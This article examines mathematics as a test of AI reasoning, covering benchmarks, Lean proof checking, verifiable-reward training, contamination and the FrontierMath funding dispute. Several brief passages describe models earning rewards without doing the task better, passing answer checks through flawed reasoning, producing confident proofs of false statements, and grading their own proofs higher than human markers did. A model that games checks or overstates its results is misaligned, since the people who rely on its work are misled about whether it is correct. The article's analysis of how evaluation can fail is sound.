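# Mathematics as a Test of AI Reasoning, and the Race to Prove Open Conjectures

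## Why AI companies test reasoning with mathematics

AI companies use mathematics to measure how well their models reason. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Reasoning here means working through a problem whose later steps depend on the earlier ones. The tests started with school arithmetic, then moved to competition problems and research questions. They now include open problems, which have no known solution, such as some posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

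The companies also hope that mathematics will help them develop general intelligence, as well as measure reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, explains their interest by saying that people have come to think general intelligence will need both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics. Whether mathematical scores can support that hope depends partly on what a proof is and how a computer checks one.

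### Proofs, conjectures and benchmarks

A proof is a chain of steps that derives a statement from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even starts by writing them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are integers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1) and is therefore even. Checking a million pairs would not prove this, because an unchecked pair could still be an exception.

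An open conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has proved or disproved. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster way of finding the lowest point of a function, but for 42 years nobody could prove that the method always settles at that point. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, proved it in the autumn of 2025 with the help of ChatGPT, as Quanta Magazine recounts.

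A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most mathematical benchmarks ask only for a final answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents one such benchmark. In one of its problems, Tom owns six marbles, of which three are yellow and look the same, while the other three are red, green and blue. The model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The model writes its working and puts the answer, 7, in a marked box. A program ignores the working and compares the boxed answer with the stored one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

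### How Lean checks a proof

To check the working too, a computer needs it in a form that leaves nothing to interpretation. Harrison, in *Formal Proof*, defines a formal proof as one in a precise artificial language that admits only a fixed repertoire of steps, so that a mechanical process can verify it. Lean is a programming language of this kind. The theorem about odd numbers might look like this in Lean:

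```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b + 1) := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for any natural numbers a and b, the two sides are equal. The rest is the proof, which here is one word, `omega`, the name of a small program that searches for a derivation in simple arithmetic. For a research theorem, the proof can run to thousands of lines. The search program doesn't have to be trusted, because it must produce a complete derivation in a minimal inner language, which a separate component, the kernel, checks and accepts or rejects. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean's designers keep the kernel small to make the system more trustworthy, since users can then rely on a proof without relying on all the convenience features built around the kernel.

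A proof that the kernel accepts can still have problems. An author can write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and a theorem that depends on the gap will still show the usual tick marks. Listing the theorem's axioms reveals the gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, the tool confirms that the submitted proof is for exactly that statement, and several independently written kernels can then check the proof.

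No tool can confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0. A careless formalization, or translation into a formal language, can therefore turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one. Somebody has to read the statement and every definition in it, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

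### From a check to a reward

The check that grades a test can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward is verifiable if an automatic check computes it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Chat models are commonly trained using a second model that learns to score answers, and *Tulu 3* replaced that second model with a checking function.

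The function can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the description of a Chinese reasoning model, a rule gives credit when the boxed answer to a mathematics problem is correct and further credit, equally weighted, for keeping to the required format. The developers avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, models tend to find ways of earning such a grader's approval without doing the task better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the objective as a loss to be made small. Turned round, training tries to make this quantity large:

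E[verify(y, y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's response and y* is the stored correct answer. In the simplest case, verify is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the first term is the model's average pass rate. The second term measures how far the model π has drifted from π_ref, the version that training started with, and β sets how large the penalty for drifting is.

The guide describes one remaining failure, in which a response passes the check without being right. This is fairly common when only the final answer is checked. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had already noted solutions that reached the correct number through flawed reasoning, and a rule that checks only the boxed answer rewards those along with the sound ones. Lean is much stricter, and Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system in it by reinforcement learning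 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof earned 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point below the gold-medal threshold (Google DeepMind, 2024).

A company can train a model on millions of automatically checked attempts at mathematics problems, which it cannot do for, say, legal judgement. This makes mathematics attractive for training, but it also means that mathematical scores may rise faster than the other abilities a company hopes they indicate.

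### Five premises

The argument for mathematics as a test of reasoning has five premises, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 test all of them.

1. Answers can be checked.
2. Difficulty has no ceiling.
3. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a new or open problem.
4. One wrong step spoils a long argument.
5. Success in mathematics carries over to other reasoning.

Premise 1 relies on the generator–verifier gap, the difference between how hard a solution is to find and how easy it is to check. Cobbe and colleagues used this gap by having one model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model pick the most promising, which helped about as much as making the first model thirty times larger. But only final answers and formal proofs can be checked easily and reliably. A proof in ordinary prose needs an expert or another model to judge it, and judges vary. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026),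 from the team that runs the testing platform MathArena, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) 58.9%, while the human reviewers' final score was 47.0%. GPT-5.4's scores were within a point of the humans' for all three models compared. Formal proofs avoid this problem but seem harder for models to produce. The platform's best model in May 2026 answered 74% of final-answer questions from recent research papers but could prove only 17% of a set of research statements in Lean. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is rough.

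Premise 2 looks safest, since mathematics does not run out of hard questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, placed contest problems on a single scale of difficulty and found that the public models of 2025 scored above 95% on everything up to a rating of 5, while GPT-5 scored above 67% on problems rated 6 and 7. Contest problems don't get much harder than that, but research problems do. The scale measures how hard problems are for people, however. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a picture-based contest for middle-school pupils that is much easier for humans than the high-school competitions, yet the best models do about equally well on both. A problem that is harder for people is not necessarily harder for a model, so a good score on hard problems does not guarantee a good score on easy ones.

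Contamination threatens premise 3. It occurs when the text a model learned from contains a problem's solution, or much of it. Even a newly released problem may be only partly new. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on competitions within hours or days of the problems' release, then searched the web for the problems. They found that eight of the thirty problems on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) already existed online in a similar form. Most of the eight were easy, and their effect on the results was small. An open problem should be safer still, provided no forgotten paper contains the solution.

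Small error rates compound over a long proof. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it completes a 100-step argument without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A long proof can therefore separate two models that perform almost identically on short problems. This works only if a person or program checks the steps, and boxed-answer benchmarks check only the final answer.

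Premise 5, that gains in mathematics transfer to other kinds of reasoning, matters most to the companies and has the least evidence so far. Hendrycks and colleagues chose mathematics to test what they called problem-solving ability, which involves analysing a problem, picking good heuristics out of many and chaining them together. These skills are also used outside mathematics. In the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues call mathematics the epitome of complex reasoning. These are reasons to expect transfer, but showing it would require comparing gains in mathematics with gains elsewhere.

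### From school problems to open ones

The early benchmarks each challenged AI models for a few years. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, contains 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school pupil could solve. Their largest model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Extending the trend in their results, they estimated that a model with ordinary fine-tuning would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that GPT-4 reached 92%.

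The MATH benchmark has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The first models tested on it scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of twenty problems, a university student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Extrapolating from the early models' results suggested that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%.

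Both forecasts assumed that the method would stay the same while the models grew. Hendrycks and colleagues said so, and called for new algorithms. The new method was to train models to reason at length before answering. Balunovic and colleagues show that models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. Scores jumped with o1 and similar models, and a year later the best were above 90%.

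The AIME is also saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. It has fifteen questions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the median contestant, already selected for ability, gets between four and six right. Vals AI's *AIME*, a testing company's leaderboard for the 2024 and 2025 papers, lists GPT-4o from August 2024 at 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98% in April 2026. The company no longer runs the test on new models. It has also retired its 500-problem selection from MATH, where the top score in Vals AI's *MATH 500* was 96.4%.

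Testing moved from answers to proofs partly because answer-only tests were saturated, and partly because of an old complaint, repeated by Balunovic and colleagues, that a model can get the correct number by recognising a pattern or trying every possibility. When they had people grade full proofs from the 2025 IMO, GPT-5 came first with 38%, though it averaged 91% on four answer-only competitions. Some of that difference is because the IMO is harder. Scores on proofs also rose quickly. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 exam, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*.

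By then, testers had nearly run out of contests. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and no better-known competition for school pupils exists to replace it. Contest problems are also known to have solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon. Research offers no such guarantee, and an open problem may be false as stated. Testers turned to open problems for both reasons, although these are harder to score because there is no answer key.

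### How a score can mislead

Most progress on benchmarks comes from hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model or method and keeping whatever raises a chosen score. This is ordinary engineering and it works, but it becomes a problem when the score stands in for something else, as a mathematics score does for reasoning. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) cites the law when discussing some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did substantially worse on new problems of the same kind.

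Their study is the cleanest test of whether models have memorised benchmark problems. The team, at the company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other annotators, given fifteen minutes, solved slightly more of the new problems than the old, so the new set was not harder. Some models scored up to 8% lower on it. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had partly memorised it. But the leading models at the time hardly dropped at all, and Phi-2, a small model that did drop, still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation had inflated some scores but did not explain the models' ability. Balunovic and colleagues found a similar pattern on the AIME, where many models scored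 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict. The usual defence is a held-out set of problems that the companies being tested cannot see, which requires more than keeping the problems off the internet. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, is private, but Balunovic and colleagues object that certain organisations have had access to it.

Training narrowed to the test is harder to detect, because the model really does improve at that kind of problem. But the test loses construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. When asked for a proof, early reasoning models sometimes put the entire proof in an answer box or behaved as if every question wanted a number. *Beyond Benchmarks* examined a subtler problem by altering results from recent papers to make them false, then asking models to prove them. GPT-5.5 spotted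 the problem or admitted it could not prove the statement 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the USAMO, but contest scores don't reveal this weakness because a contest question that begins "prove that" is always about something true. It is unclear whether training on such questions caused the habit of trying to prove false statements, though it seems a reasonable guess.

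Lucky runs need neither leaked problems nor specialised training. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems and a model solves each with probability 0.3. The variance of its score is p(1 − p)/N, the formula Balunovic and colleagues use for their error bars:

0.3 × 0.7 / 50 = 0.0042

Suppose a model's expected score on a test is 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A team builds ten equally good versions of the model and tests each once. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score averages 30 + 1.54 × 6.5, or about 40%. The team keeps the top-scoring version and sees a ten-point gain, even though the model hasn't improved. The chance that at least one of the ten versions scores 40% or more is about 59%. If the team gives the top-scoring version the same test again, its expected score is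 still 30%.

The calculation assumes that a model has the same chance of solving every problem. A model that always solved the same 15 problems and never the other 35 would score 30% every time, so picking its best score would not inflate the result. Actual models fall between these two cases, so the inflation is usually smaller than ten points. Repeating each problem reduces it further. The best of ten would average 35% with four attempts at each problem, as on MathArena, and between 33% and 34% with the eight that Vals AI used for the AIME.

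How a company counts attempts can greatly change a model's reported score. Pass@k is the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is useful to a user only if something other than the answer key can pick out the successful attempt, as the proof checker Lean can. GPT-5's IMO score of 38% is an intermediate case, because the model had to pick out its own best attempt. The harness, the software around a model in a test, generated 32 proofs per problem and had the model choose among them. One of the human judges looked at some of the raw proofs and guessed that scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection.

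With open conjectures, reporting only the successes hides how often models fail, but a correct proof is still correct even if it took ten thousand attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Estimating how likely a model is to solve the next problem also requires the number of failures, which companies seldom have a reason to announce.

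## FrontierMath: secret problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, when the leading models were close to saturating GSM8K and MATH. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. Terence Tao called some of them extremely difficult and thought AI might not solve the hardest for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. At release, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, one model could solve 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI had added after the release.

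### How the problems work

The model being tested receives a problem and can reason and run Python code until it reaches a token limit, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives as one million. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The model then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression. It earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

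Because a program checks the answers, the benchmark can be large. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a Tier 4 contributor's account, contrasts it with First Proof, a project that issues ten problems at a time because people have to check the proofs. But a model can get credit for an answer it can't justify, so contributors try to make the answers hard to guess. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls a rule that each answer be one exact number of at least 20 digits or so, though answers in the lower tiers can be shorter. A model can still guess a long answer by computing small cases, spotting a pattern and extrapolating. One contributor, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critical essay from early 2025, said that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.

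FrontierMath has four tiers. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems but allow more advanced methods. Tier 2 is at the level of an advanced graduate student, and Tier 3 is closer to the exploratory research of an early doctorate. For Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into a single question with a checkable answer. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Together, the models had solved three of its fifty problems, relying on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

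### A sample problem

Epoch AI has made twelve of the problems public. In one, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients, contain only odd powers, begin with x^19 and end with −19x. The solver submits p(19) as the answer.

Any curve of this kind contains the line x = y, and for most polynomials the rest is a single piece. The plain power x^19 does break up, but into 19 lines (over the complex numbers), which the problem rules out. The polynomial that works is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, from a family best known in trigonometry. It satisfies

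p(t + 1/t) = t^19 + 1/t^19

To see why it works, we can write x = t + 1/t and y = s + 1/s. Then p(x) = p(y) exactly when s^19 equals t^19 or 1/t^19, so s must be t or 1/t multiplied by one of the nineteen complex 19th roots of 1. The root 1 gives the line x = y. The other eighteen roots form nine pairs, each giving one curved piece, for a total of ten pieces.

The rest is arithmetic. Let V(n) be the value at 19 of the polynomial of degree n in the same family. Then V(0) = 2, V(1) = 19 and V(n + 1) = 19 × V(n) − V(n − 1), which gives 359, then 6,802, and eventually

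V(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179

Nobody would guess that number, but a model can compute it in a few lines of code from memorized properties of Chebyshev polynomials, without proving that no other polynomial meets the conditions. That proof is the deeper part of the problem, and it uses a theorem by William Burnside about permutations of a prime number of objects.

Contributors have seen similar shortcuts on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems. The solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. On another problem, a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, seems to have skipped much of the intended work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The rules allow this, since a mathematician would look for such a paper too, but it means the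 score reflects a mixture of reasoning, recall and searching.

### OpenAI's funding and access

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and most of the people who wrote the problems didn't know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this widely known. According to the post, most contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that the contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential.

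*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI in January 2025, set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those for a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems. It had also needed permission to disclose the funding publicly, which it requested before the November launch, but it received an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

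In January 2025 Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 held-out problems, so it had no finished set to check o3's score against. For Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned, Epoch AI held back both the statements and solutions of 20 problems.

Critics' first worry was that OpenAI would train on the problems. *First Proof* (2026) notes that the form of answer that allows automatic grading also suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. But a company can keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Some critics said that people had contributed to help watch for dangerous advances, and had instead given OpenAI a target to optimize for.

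Choosing the version that happened to score highest can't explain much of o3's result. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On that many problems, if ten equally good versions of a model each had an expected score of 25%, the highest score would be about 5 points above that on average, and o3 had gained 23 points. Repeatedly adjusting the model to do better on this kind of question could have contributed more, but that would be a real, though perhaps narrow, improvement.

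Test conditions made a larger difference. For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that users could not get the higher performance from the public model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a test of that public model on a monthly Hungarian contest for high-school pupils, which requires proofs, and judges it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. It also notes that OpenAI's score on Tier 3 was 28%, barely below the 32% for all tiers. Tier 3 problems, which take a person years of extra study, were apparently not much harder for the model, at least when it only had to supply a number.

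### Did seeing the problems help?

Epoch AI can use held-out problems to test directly whether access gave OpenAI an unfair advantage. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on its 28, its models should do better on those. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that OpenAI had fitted the model to the problems it could see.

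Fisher's exact test shows how surprising this split is. Suppose that the 15 solved problems are scattered at random among the 48. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability that exactly 5 of them fall among OpenAI's 28 is

C(28, 5) × C(20, 10) / C(48, 15) ≈ 0.017

Including splits that favour the held-out set even more strongly raises the probability to 0.020. Also including splits in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely raises it to 0.027, so chance alone would produce a split at least this unlikely about 3% of the time.

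Cheating would produce the opposite split. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems are easier for models, which makes the comparison hard to trust. Suppose a model with no inside knowledge would have solved 3 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. OpenAI's access could then have added two problems to GPT-5.2 Pro's score and produced the same result. A large advantage is unlikely, since a model that had memorised 28 solutions should solve far more than 5 of those problems, but the test can't rule out a small one.

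Epoch AI has published similar figures for two other models in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last column gives the two-sided probability of the split arising by chance.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 | 0.03 |
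| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | about 0.2 |

The three Tier 4 results all lean the same way, but they are hardly independent, because successive models mostly solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved. On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction that would suggest access to the solutions helped. It could easily be due to chance, but with only 53 held-out solutions, a test like this would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if it were about 21 points. On these tiers, the test also covers only the effect of having the solutions, since OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems.

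Models from other companies would make a better comparison. Anthropic and Google have had no access to either part of Tier 4, so if their models also do much worse on the 28 than on the held-out problems, the held-out problems are easier, and anyone could allow for that when judging OpenAI's models. High scores don't require access, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on Tiers 1–3 and on Tier 4 in June 2026.

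### Errors in 42% of the problems

A problem with a wrong stored answer looks just like a problem that no model can solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but assumed 10% to be cautious. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it estimated that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the day. The 10% allowance for errors was much too small. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 42% of all the problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

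According to 量子位, OpenAI found more errors than expected in FrontierMath problems while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems, which mathematicians reviewed one by one. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Earlier corrections give an idea of what they were like. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grading program and one with a faulty question, and GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both. In a public sample problem, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, which wasn't the question its author had meant to ask. Another public sample contained a formula that made no sense, and apparently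 nobody reported it for four months. abvx's blog post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* lists lost signs, answers off by one and correct solutions wrongly copied into the checking code, but gives no source. All of these mistakes are easy to make in a long calculation, and when only the final number counts, any one of them ruins the problem.

The corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system of the same name, made up of cooperating AI agents, solved 23 of 48 problems on the old Tier 4, or 48%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. abvx gives the system's score on the corrected Tier 4 as roughly 76%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version that June. Comparing that with the old 48% would make its lead look like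 40 points instead of about 12.

Comparisons between models on the old version are therefore mostly still valid, but the old percentages understate what the models could do. The held-out comparison is now less certain because it used the old answers. If more of the faulty problems were among OpenAI's 28, that would explain part of the gap. But a model that had memorised the stored answers would have earned credit even where those answers were wrong, so the low score on those 28 is still evidence against memorisation.

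Using models to look for errors may bias the scores in the models' favor. A wrong stored answer gets noticed when the models disagree with it, so one that matches their own mistake can easily be missed. FrontierMath isn't unusual in containing errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found faulty problems or answers in every one, and it too concluded that the published scores had substantially understated the models' ability.

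### Scores in September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, gives these scores on the corrected Tier 4:

| Model | Score | Problems solved, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

The problem counts are calculated from the percentages. Each score is the model's best at any setting for how long it reasons, which probably overstates the performance of all four slightly.

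Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, so AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. Pantone wrote that problem too. He said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Epoch AI now calls Tier 4 saturated, and this is true for the highest-scoring models. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are only four problems apart, and two equally good models would differ by that much roughly one time in five. The tier can still distinguish Astra from Claude Opus 5. Tiers 1–3 have more problems, so they can detect smaller differences, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 87% on them in June. Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved. On a set of 68 of these, Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra scored 3% and the other four systems they tested scored zero.

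## The 2025 Olympiad and First Proof: written proofs marked by people

FrontierMath's grading program checks only the answer a model submits. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and such a program would give full credit. Anyone reading the working would see that the method is wrong, because it also turns 26/63 into 2/3.

A person marking a written proof must check whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and whether each theorem it uses exists and applies. At the IMO, each of the six problems is worth seven points, and markers can give partial credit for progress. On MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues also have judges grade proofs criterion by criterion. Journals ask expert referees whether a paper is correct, new and clear enough to publish, and what the author must fix first.

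In spring 2025, human marking of written proofs revealed a weakness that answer-only contests had not shown. For a study called *Proof or Bluff?*, members of the MathArena team had people mark models' proofs from that year's USAMO. Even the top models at the time scored below 25%, according to Balunovic and colleagues. A year later, the best score on the contest was close to full marks.

### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

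At the 2025 IMO, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) describes these as the first AI results above the gold-medal threshold. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) notes that both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and failed only on problem 6.

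Google DeepMind entered the Olympiad officially, and the IMO graded and certified its result. OpenAI did not enter, but it ran its model on the contest problems under the contestants' conditions, two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and had former medallists grade the proofs, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*.

The choice of markers mattered because the gold threshold that year was 35, so losing one point would have made either result a silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind made this argument against OpenAI's claim, adding that outsiders did not have access to the IMO's official marking guidelines. But OpenAI published its proofs, and no one seems to have found a serious error in them, so the score is probably right.

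The companies also disagreed about timing. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's result on Saturday 19 July, right after the closing ceremony and before the party. Google DeepMind waited until Monday. The organisers had asked AI companies to hold back their results, by some accounts for a week, so that attention would go to the students. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected this request. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had not been working with the IMO, and that it had waited until the ceremony ended, as the one organiser it spoke to had asked. Both accounts can be true, since Google DeepMind had agreed to the organisers' terms and OpenAI had not. Staying outside the official process let OpenAI announce first, and for two days it was the only company to have announced a gold-medal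 score.

The IMO's certification was also limited to the proofs themselves, not how the models had produced them. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had intervened.

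The public could not use these models either. GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month, scored 38% when MathArena tested it on the same problems, compared with 83% for the two internal models.

### Full marks in 2026

By the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, that gap had closed. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported full marks for their models. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* explains that the companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions and that the rules forbade human help.

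People outside the companies got similar results from other models. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the coding software maker Cline, describes a test to find the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored 30 points under blind grading, one above the gold threshold. The run cost 12 cents, about 140 times less than the run with Claude Fable 5.

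A one-point margin in one run doesn't show that the cheap model would reliably win gold. But the IMO is now saturated for the leading models, so telling them apart requires written proofs of harder problems.

### First Proof's trial round

Eleven mathematicians, among them the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had already started looking for harder problems. On 5 February 2026 they posted ten questions from their own research under the name *First Proof*. The questions were lemmas, small theorems proved on the way to a larger one. They had solved all ten, with proofs of at most five pages, but had published none of them. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and gave everyone about a week to solve the questions. One of the eleven, Daniel Spielman of Yale, complained that people at AI companies wrote almost all the papers about AI doing mathematics. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement,"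 he said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

The organisers had themselves tried public models on the ten problems. The models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, adds that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already. An archived copy of Hairer's website also contained a sketch of the proof for problem 1, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps. So the organisers could not fully exclude contamination even with unpublished problems, though having part of a solution online didn't always help the models.

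OpenAI posted proofs from an internal model on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, an assessment the company's researchers had made with advice from outside experts. Mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six that same day. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, lowers the number to five and withdraws the proof of problem 2.

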